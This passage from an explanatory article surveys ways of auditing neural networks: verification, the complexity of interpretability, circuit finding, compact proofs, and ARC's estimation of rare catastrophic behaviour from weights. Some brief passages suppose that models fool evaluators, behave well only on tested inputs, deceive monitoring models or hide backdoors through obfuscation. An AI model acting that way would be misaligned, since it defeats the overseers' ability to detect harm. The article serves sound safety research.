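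Many current tools first compute bounds on what each neuron can output. In the two-clause network, each neuron outputs at most 1, so f is at least 0. The true minimum is 1, which can be proved by splitting on whether the first neuron is active. If it is active, a + b + c is below 1, which makes the second neuron inactive, so f is at least 1. If it is inactive, only the second neuron can lower f, so f is again at least 1. The proof needs two cases instead of four, and on larger networks good bounds can eliminate far more cases.

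Developers of these tools compete every year. The 2025 round had 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 weights to about 138 million, though most have fewer than 10 million. A network's inclusion does not mean that tools reliably succeed on it, since they may run out of time. The largest network, an image classifier, came with 18 questions and an average time limit of 20 minutes per question.

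The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. One benchmark includes a network with 67 million weights but only two inputs. Many questions about image classifiers cover only images almost identical to a given one, so a proof does not apply to other images. The sentence classifier in the competition has about 4,000 weights, while a large language model has billions.

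Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run networks round their results. Even when a proof is complete, an input very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can therefore fall on one side in the proof and on the other in use.

### Explaining a single decision

An auditor may want to know why a model rejected one applicant. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures how hard it is to answer such questions for three types of model that take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision.

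| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k features that settles it? | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these features would the model approve? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

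For a linear model, the first question can be answered by ranking the features by how much changing each one would move the score towards the opposite decision, and then changing the top k. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Even an honest developer who has the weights may therefore be unable to compute, for a network, the explanation that lets an auditor check a linear classifier's use of a feature with one query.

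The second question asks whether every applicant who shares these features gets the same decision. Verifying this is coNP-complete, so one counterexample confirms a "no", but a "yes" may have no short proof. The third question adds a search over sets of features, and each set would need its own verification. Its class, Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems that researchers believe would stay hard even if NP-complete problems could be solved instantly.

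#P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, and here the linear model does worse than the tree. Its weights can encode a knapsack problem, a close relative of subset-sum. However, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model to within any chosen percentage of its true value. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks. Sampling does not contradict this, because it gives the approval rate only to within some number of percentage points. A percentage of the true count is much stricter and requires telling no approvals at all from one approval among 2^100 applicants.

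These hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers, so they don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues separate them with parameterized complexity, which treats one number as small, here the number k of features that may change. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that may grow very quickly with k but grows only polynomially with everything else. With k = 20 and an input of size one million, a running time of 2^k × size, which meets this definition, is about 10^12 steps, while size^k, which doesn't, is 10^120. By this measure, the first question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, assuming that a standard hierarchy of problems doesn't collapse.

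### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers also ask which neurons produce a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it gives the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is set to zero. A local circuit does this on certain known inputs, and a global circuit does it on all inputs.

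The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so an explanation is only useful if the circuit is small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example that shows why "small" needs a definition. A network reads two bits, x and y. Its six parts compute y, x, x, x + y, x + y and 0, and the network adds the results modulo 2, so its output is always y. The first part is sufficient alone. The second and fourth are sufficient together, because x + x + y equals y, but neither is sufficient alone. The first three are also sufficient together. An auditor who removed each of these three parts on its own would conclude that all three are necessary, even though the circuit still works without both copies of x.

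Many versions of the search for a small sufficient circuit are NP-hard, even for a single known input. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10^41 subsets of 20 neurons, and no known method avoids an exponential search in every case. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even when the network has few layers. For many circuit questions, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the best one or within any chosen percentage of it. These questions remain hard to approximate even if the method is allowed to fail occasionally.

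Narrower questions are easier to answer, and some are fixed-parameter tractable. For example, an auditor may want to know which combinations of 20 particular neurons can be switched off without changing the output on one input. Trying all 2^20 combinations takes about a million runs, and the time per run grows in proportion to the size of the network.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify a kind of circuit that an auditor can find quickly. This "quasi-minimal" circuit contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Suppose the auditor switches off neurons in a fixed order. The behaviour is there at the start and gone by the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron destroys it. Repeated halving finds such a point in a network of a million neurons with 20 checks. The auditor then has a working circuit and knows one neuron it needs, but the circuit may still contain any number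 of unnecessary neurons.

Each check of a local circuit is a run of the network, but each check for a guarantee over a whole region of inputs is a verification problem. Hadad and colleagues make these verification checks by joining a network and its circuit at their inputs and using a verifier to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. In a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten checks, while finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million. They report that tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network, so the guarantee over a region has some value.

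### Turning a network into a decision tree

If a network's behaviour has a simple description, an auditor could look for it and study it instead of the network. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, calls this task PAC-distillation. The auditor has a source model f, including its weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. They must find a model g in a simpler class, such as small decision trees, that approximates f with error at most ε and confidence 1 − δ. By contrast, a PAC learner sees only f's answers on the random inputs.

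Access to f greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If every source model has arbitrarily accurate copies in the simpler class, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, however many models the two classes contain. For 1 percent error and 95 percent confidence, this is about 300 inputs, compared with about 550 billion under the earlier PAC bound for a classifier with a billion 8-bit weights. The auditor can compute f's output on any input, so the sample is needed only to show which inputs are common. The result covers only the number of inputs, and the search for g may still take an impractical amount of computation.

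To make the search efficient, Boix-Adserà assumes that the network computes a decision tree internally and has a "linear representation property". Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether income is high and then whether debt is low. The property requires that some weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Every other partial path through the tree must have a weighted sum that indicates in the same way whether its conditions hold. The auditor can then use the activations to narrow down which combinations of conditions belong to the tree.

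If the inputs are uniformly random bits, the algorithm recovers an equivalent tree in time polynomial in the number of input bits, the size of the tree, the number of activations and the size of the weights in those sums. For other input distributions, the time can grow as 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. The best earlier algorithm, which used only queries to the network, took slightly more than polynomial time on uniform inputs.

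Boix-Adserà extracted decision trees from real networks, but he had trained those networks to learn such trees. Most networks compute functions that a small tree can't express, and he is exploring whether the same property could help distil networks into richer classes of models.

### Shorter proofs of accuracy

An auditor could also keep the original network and use an understanding of its mechanism to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each input number gets.

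Gross and colleagues found that attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 from each number to the next larger one, and that the head copies whatever it attends to. Their proofs use this description to compute a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights. Where the description leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

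| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with a cheaper bound on attention | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models. The first proof runs a model on all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs, which was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 3, 7, 50, 12, it checks inputs made from 50, 12 and 3 and from 50, 12 and 7. If the model is right on all of these, the structure of attention guarantees that it is right on the original. If the model is wrong on any of them, the proof counts the original as a failure, so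 the bound drops to 95.3 percent.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over triples of numbers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, as in a large language model, would give 10^15 triples but only 10^10 pairs. To work with pairs, the proofs bound different parts of the model separately, which can make the overall bound very loose. Suppose one part contributes 10 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, while a second contributes within 1 of 0 for the first group and within 1 of 10 for the rest. The total is always at least 9, but adding the two separate minimums gives −1. The averaging step moves the second part's average for each group into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the second varies only between −1 and 1, and the bound is 9. In the transformers, this step doubled the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

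The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the proof that runs every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 more points. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of a given length, the bounds were tighter for models that more closely matched the explanation used in the proof. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since an explanation that leaves out something important yields a weak bound.

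### Why the unexplained part grows

The models' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is very simple, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. A short proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying and bound the size of the part left out. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Multiplying the matrices in full avoids this loose bound but makes the proof longer.

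Real errors partly cancel, but a worst-case proof can't rely on this. The sum of 10,000 independent errors, each either +1 or −1, is typically about 100, but without information about how the errors are related, a proof must allow for 10,000. Later layers of a deep network can magnify this overestimate. Avoiding it requires either showing why the errors partly cancel or calculating them exactly. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand, in which case proofs for larger models would have to include much of the raw computation. Their evidence comes from one-layer models that lack several standard components.

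### Do hard cases matter for trained networks?

The hardness theorems cover networks built to encode logic puzzles, and nobody trains a network for that purpose. Katz and colleagues expected their tool to do badly in the worst case, but on the collision-avoidance networks it could ignore many neurons. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case and call for research into which features of a model determine how hard it is to interpret in practice.

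Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because researchers know too little about trained networks to say which cases are typical. The theorems then show which questions an auditor can hope to answer without further assumptions. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that worst-case results seem to give a lower bound on the difficulty in practice, citing experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagreed or returned circuits that did not reproduce the network's behaviour. This second argument is much weaker, because those methods may simply be poor.

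The first argument is stronger, because anyone who expects trained networks to be easy to analyze has to name the property that makes them so. Boix-Adserà names one, the linear representation property, and an auditor can test for parts of it. The compact proofs rely on a simple attention pattern in a similar way. So far, researchers have used these properties to produce proofs or extract trees only for small networks trained on artificial tasks, and a developer with something to hide could build a network that lacks them. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up some certainty instead, by replacing worst-case limits on the unexplained parts with estimates of how those parts typically behave.

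## Estimating behaviour from weights without running samples

Without a worst-case proof, an auditor can still try to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights. This is the main research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC wants to estimate how often a model does something rare and catastrophic, even if the model has never done it in testing.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post that sets out the programme, gives an example in which a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in 10^18, so an auditor would need about 10^18 runs to see a flagged output. But if the auditor has worked out from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate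 the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

The saving depends entirely on independence. If some shared cause raised the joint probability to one in a billion, the product would be a billion times too low, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The auditor therefore has to use the network's structure to establish independence.

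### The matching sampling principle

ARC does not expect such a large saving on every network. Its general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

To state it, split each input into a context c and a remainder x, and write M_θ(c, x) for the output of a network with architecture M and weights θ. The auditor wants the average output over random x for a given c. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has some advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

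1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times 1/ε² runs' worth of computing time.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over random x, and E_c is the mean over random contexts. The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 runs, in roughly the same time.

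Without the random context, there would be only one average to estimate, and the advice could simply contain the answer. With a context of 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, far too many to list in advice of the permitted length. The advice therefore has to contain something that helps with most contexts, and ARC takes that to be a description of the network's structure.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC uses it for estimators that deduce the average from the network's structure and don't treat tested inputs as representative. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and an estimator's only advice is a crude argument that the network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate would be 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because each run determines the output for only one input. If the network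 does return 1 on every input, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and an estimator given that explanation as advice could return 1.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies the same rule to a network's parts. A mechanistic estimator must not treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they are correlated on 100 samples. It may select inputs to examine at random, but it must not generalize from them to other inputs. The rule is strict because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that an auditor tries.

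ARC argues that deduction should be able to match sampling because any departure from a simple prediction that is too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and a simple argument predicts that it returns 1 half the time, but the true rate is about 49 percent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on about 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. If the advice identifies those bits, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact rate.

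With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check half the combinations and assume that half of the rest return 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Because the advantage can be this small, the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case would do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

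The principle implies that useful advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. ARC plans to collect it while the network trains.

### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most complete result is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Each layer has n neurons. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs.

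The first layer is easy. A neuron there adds up n Gaussian inputs multiplied by its weights, so the sum z is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance close to 2. If the variance is exactly 2, the mean after the ReLU is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/4)/√(4π) dz = 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

This takes no samples. An auditor who averaged random runs would need about 2.7 million of them for a standard error of 0.0005.

In the second layer the sums are no longer Gaussian. For example, if a neuron subtracts one first-layer output from another, independent one, the difference has mean 0 and variance 1.36. A Gaussian with that mean and variance would have a mean of 0.466 after the ReLU, but the true value is 0.399, so the mean and variance do not capture enough of the distribution's shape.

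Cumulants supply the missing information. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever remains of a three-way average once the means and covariances have contributed their share:

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

Higher orders follow the same pattern. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In the subtraction example, a correction based on the fourth cumulant moves the estimate from 0.466 to 0.442, about a third of the way to the true value. A neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and a few cumulants describe it much better.

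Cumulant propagation carries cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network. It starts with the inputs, whose only non-zero cumulant is their variance of 1, and alternates between two steps.

The first step multiplies by a layer's weights. If Z_a is the sum of W_ai X_i over all neurons i, then

κ(Z_a, Z_b) = Σ_i Σ_j W_ai W_bj κ(X_i, X_j).

Third-order cumulants use three weights per term, and so on. This step introduces no error of its own.

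The second step applies the activation function, and the approximation happens here. The algorithm replaces the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their input is Gaussian. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 2, the sum begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.564 + 0.5z + 0.141(z² − 2) + …

The constant is the mean from the first-layer calculation. If two neurons have jointly Gaussian inputs with covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is then

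0.25C + 0.040C² + …

When the inputs are not Gaussian, the formula has extra terms containing the higher cumulants. The algorithm truncates this series and passes the results to the next layer.

For two different neurons in a network 256 wide, the covariance C is typically around 0.1, and the first term of the series alone is within 2 percent of the right answer. But the same formula also has to give each neuron's own variance, where C is 2. In that case the first term gives 0.5, while the true variance is 0.682, and widening the network does not reduce this error.

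Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by also expanding powers of the activation function. The mean of the squared ReLU output is 1, which gives the correct variance of 1 − 0.564² = 0.682. When K is odd, they also track one more number from the next order up. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance, which the algorithm needs to calculate the spread of the next layer's inputs. In a test without these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the network grew wider.

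Storage is also a problem, because the third-order cumulants of 1,024 neurons form a table with about a billion entries. From the third order up, using a compressed form of the highest-order table cuts computing time by a factor of about n without changing the result.

### The theorem and the experiments

One run of a network with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps, so sampling needs about n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the compressed algorithm needs only about n/ε².

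The theorem treats the number of layers as fixed while the width n grows, and includes the effect of depth in a constant. It covers polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend it. The target accuracy must be high, with ε² at most on the order of 1/n². Matching that by sampling takes on the order of n² runs, or about 65,000 for a width of 256. For looser targets, the theorem guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor. It also doesn't cover ever greater precision at a fixed width, where adding higher orders can make the estimate worse. The error bound is an average over random networks, so a particular network could exceed it.

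The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed algorithm was about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the gain was roughly 10 to 100 times, and sometimes more. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Actual running times are less favourable, because operations that barely add to the operation count take up most of the time in the current code.

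### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Using about as much compute as 5,700 runs, the third-order method had a relative error below 30 percent on events with a probability near 1 in 570,000. With the same compute, plain sampling would nearly always return zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of around 1 in 50 million.

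A formula can estimate the tail of a distribution without examples from the tail, but it needs accurate cumulants. If the last neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, it exceeds 3 about 2.9 times in 10 million. Overstating the standard deviation by 1 percent raises the estimate to 3.7 in 10 million. This event is also very simple, since only one neuron has to cross a threshold.

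Wu and Hilton studied a harder version of the problem, in which the target token is rarely a small transformer's top choice. Their alternative to importance sampling, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its activations. The simpler version records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest one and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a gap of zero is five standard deviations below the average, so the estimated probability that the token is the top choice is about 3 in 10 million.

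The other version splits the hidden vector just before the last layer into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. From 65,536 runs it gets about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to detect events with probability near one in a billion. If the two parts are related, the estimate is wrong.

Both versions beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. Neither is mechanistic in ARC's sense, because both assume that the observed runs are typical. Their advantage over importance sampling is that they don't have to find an input that causes the event.

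### The 2026 estimation contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, opened a public contest for programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer. According to AIcrowd, a program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Its score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, which has a set minimum, and lower scores are better. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers said they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

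In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One successful variation replaces random inputs with a fixed set. Doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so a formula can handle the input's length exactly, leaving only its direction to average over. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used directions spread very evenly around the sphere and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The directions are the same for every network, so the method doesn't use the weights to choose them.

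Cumulant propagation did poorly at this depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the published entries and was prepared with help from a language model. In its first edition, the gain from ARC's third-order method falls from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One contestant matched that method with a five-hundredth of the compute by multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992, a fitted constant that nobody has derived. The best new cumulant variant cut the third-order method's error by 77 percent, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a fixed set of directions on the same networks.

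The two approaches can be combined. Another entry in the jamesrahenry survey ran a fixed set of inputs through the whole network and used a cumulant estimate for layer 9 to correct the final average. This reduced the error by 17.6 percent. The survey covers only published methods, and many high-scoring contestants published nothing.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to help cumulant methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of these methods, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers. Sampling with N runs has an error of 1/N on the same scale.

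| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 32 | 16 |
| (L/n)³, for the third-order method | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |
| 1/N, for sampling with the full budget | about 1/65,000 | about 1/65,000 |

The table predicts that the change of shape lowers the bound for the third-order method by a factor of 512 and does not affect sampling. It can't predict which method performs better, because the constant is unknown.

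The public scores fit this pattern. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026 and scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into reducing its computation. The entry also approximates part of the fourth-order information by multiplying each layer's covariances by a single fitted number, which halved the error for reasons that remain unexplained.

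The description comes from a single contestant, who directed a language model to write all the code and doesn't know what the leading entries do. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will use networks that no contestant has seen. Based on the interim scores, estimates from weights can beat sampling by a wide margin on networks of the right shape, but in Phase 1 this advantage disappeared when the network was deep for its width.

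### From random to trained networks

Language models have trained weights rather than random ones. When ARC announced the contest, it said that estimating well from the weights of trained networks was hard even for tiny models.

ARC's first serious attempt, in 2025, concerned networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the weights into that layer stay random and training adjusts only the weights out of it. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because training can produce weights that make the high-order cumulants the largest, and the method discards those. ARC instead approximates the network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice contains the polynomial's coefficients, and it can hold all the necessary ones if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator must match.

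The estimator then has to turn these coefficients into cumulants of the output, each of which is an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force approximates these sums well enough. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete method.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random teacher 16 neurons wide. They used gradients of the estimated error instead of the error on sampled examples. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may become less accurate once the student's weights are no longer random.

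A method for language models would have to handle many trained layers at once, text instead of Gaussian inputs, and attention, which multiplies activations together. ARC had not solved random transformers when it set out the programme. It expected random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs, because reusing weights makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance.

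The Alignment Research Center's blog links to a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, about the obstacles the programme faces. The most basic objection is that random networks may be the wrong place to start. A few cumulants are enough for a wide random network because nearly everything in it is close to Gaussian and most neurons are only weakly related. But training selects weights for effects that random weights would almost never produce, and these are the effects that matter to an auditor looking for a rare harmful behaviour.

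Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, with separate methods for each. But ARC has no general way to describe the structured part. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

The matching sampling principle is also difficult to refute. If an estimator fails, ARC can always reply that the estimator lacked the right advice, and without a definition of "mechanistic", people can dispute which estimators count. Specific algorithms are easy to test against sampling, as the contest does, but the failure of one is only weak evidence that no better one exists. The principle is still a very strong claim. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies someone with the right information about training could estimate how often one chess-playing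 network beats another without having them play.

Even a perfect estimator would need information about the inputs the model will receive. The weights can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn the distribution of inputs from samples. *A Mike's-Eye View* defends this use of samples on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool its evaluators, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. This defence doesn't cover attackers who write inputs to cause failures.

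The estimator also needs a precise rule for which outputs are catastrophic. ARC suggests that other AI models could examine each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model might deceive them. An accurate estimate would then give the rate at which these models flag an output, which could be far below the rate of actual catastrophes.

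## Using a record or short description of training

A complete record of a network's training run determines its weights, but using even a very short record to learn about the network's structure can take an impractical amount of computation.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case because it had no training data. As the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out, a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to determine all its weights. The program contains only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. The program and seed therefore also determine how often AlphaZero sacrifices its queen, but an auditor who wants to know may first have to repeat thousands of hours of training on specialised chips. A file of the finished weights is much longer but lets the auditor skip the training.

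### Length against running time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a random string almost always has complexity close to its own length. The complexity of AlphaZero's weights is at most the length of its training program and seed, however many weights there are.

This measure ignores running time. The time-bounded version, K^t(x), counts only programs that finish within t steps. If t is large enough to repeat the training, the complexity of AlphaZero's weights is still low. If t is only large enough to print the weights, the training program is excluded, and the shortest remaining program may be close to a compressed copy of the weights.

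Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observed a trade-off between program length and running time in small trained networks. Their data came from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once under a fixed rule. Their rule produces patterns that move along the row and collide. A short but slow program can predict a later state of the row by applying the rule repeatedly. A faster program has to include how each kind of pattern moves and what happens when two of them meet, which makes it longer.

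When a transformer predicted the final row directly, it learned more structure as its computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows became the better choice, and the estimated amount of structure in the best model dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the simple rule.

Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from chance. Take a string of 1,000 bits made of 500 pairs, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is 00 or 11. Describing it takes about 500 bits, nearly all of which record how the coins fell. Sophistication measures only the structure. It is the smallest K(S) for any set S in which x is a typical member, meaning that

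K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c,

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S, and c is a small allowance. In the example, S is the set of all strings made of 500 such pairs. A very short program describes this set, so the string's sophistication is low.

ARC hopes a similar idea can make trained networks easier to analyse. Trained weights would be extremely unusual as random draws from a normal distribution, but they might be typical draws from some other distribution. If the advice described that distribution, an estimator that works for typical draws from it could handle the trained network. ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a series of programs that all produce the weights, each longer and faster than the one before.

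No algorithm can compute K or sophistication for every string. A time limit makes K computable, but according to Finzi and colleagues, simply adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication gives every string a trivial value. The format ARC has in mind therefore still needs a working definition.

### An explainer that runs beside training

ARC's basic matching sampling principle says that useful advice exists, without saying how to find it. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center also gives a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The claim is that every T has an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into advice E(s), with

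Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T).

Given T(s) and E(s), the estimator must be at least as accurate, on average over seeds and contexts, as sampling that takes about the same time.

The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the explainer can follow the run and extend the advice as training adds structure to the weights. If the explainer takes as long as the training, total computing time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The train-and-explain version does not explicitly limit the length of the advice, as the basic principle does, but the explainer's running time limits how much it can write.

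The estimator need not be able to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If these averages follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be almost five standard deviations above the mean. The chosen network's weights may contain no structure that explains its high average. An explainer that followed the search can report that the network is the best of a million, but the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. ARC says that a version with checkable advice would have to multiply the estimator's time limit by the length of the weights, and it does not expect that much computation to be practical.

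Unchecked advice is a problem for an outside auditor because the guarantee covers only advice from the right explainer, and a developer who can falsify a model's answers can also falsify the advice. The auditor would have to run the explainer or verify that the developer ran it correctly.

For the network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights, ARC believes an explainer can learn the necessary polynomial coefficients while gradient descent runs.

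### Watching training to get around obfuscation

Efficient analysis of an obfuscated model's weights reveals nothing beyond the model's behaviour, so ARC hopes to record the structure before obfuscation hides it. Suppose a training program learns a circuit that contains a backdoor, then obfuscates the circuit with a random key. The key is part of the seed, so the explainer has access to both the key and the original circuit.

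ARC also wants the advice to include facts about the world. Whenever the model learned something new, the explainer would add it to the advice. If the model later planned to cause harm through a chemical reaction unknown to any human, the estimate of catastrophe could account for that reaction. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but that extracting them during training is probably possible.

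Explaining a model from its training record works only if the model's structure appears in readable form during the part of training that the explainer observes. A developer who fine-tunes an older model may have no record of how that model was trained. A developer could also put an already obfuscated program into the training algorithm. Under the train-and-explain principle, a suitable explainer would still exist, because the explainer may be different for every training algorithm and could contain the original program. But someone who had only the obfuscated program could not efficiently write that explainer.

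### The no-coincidence conjecture

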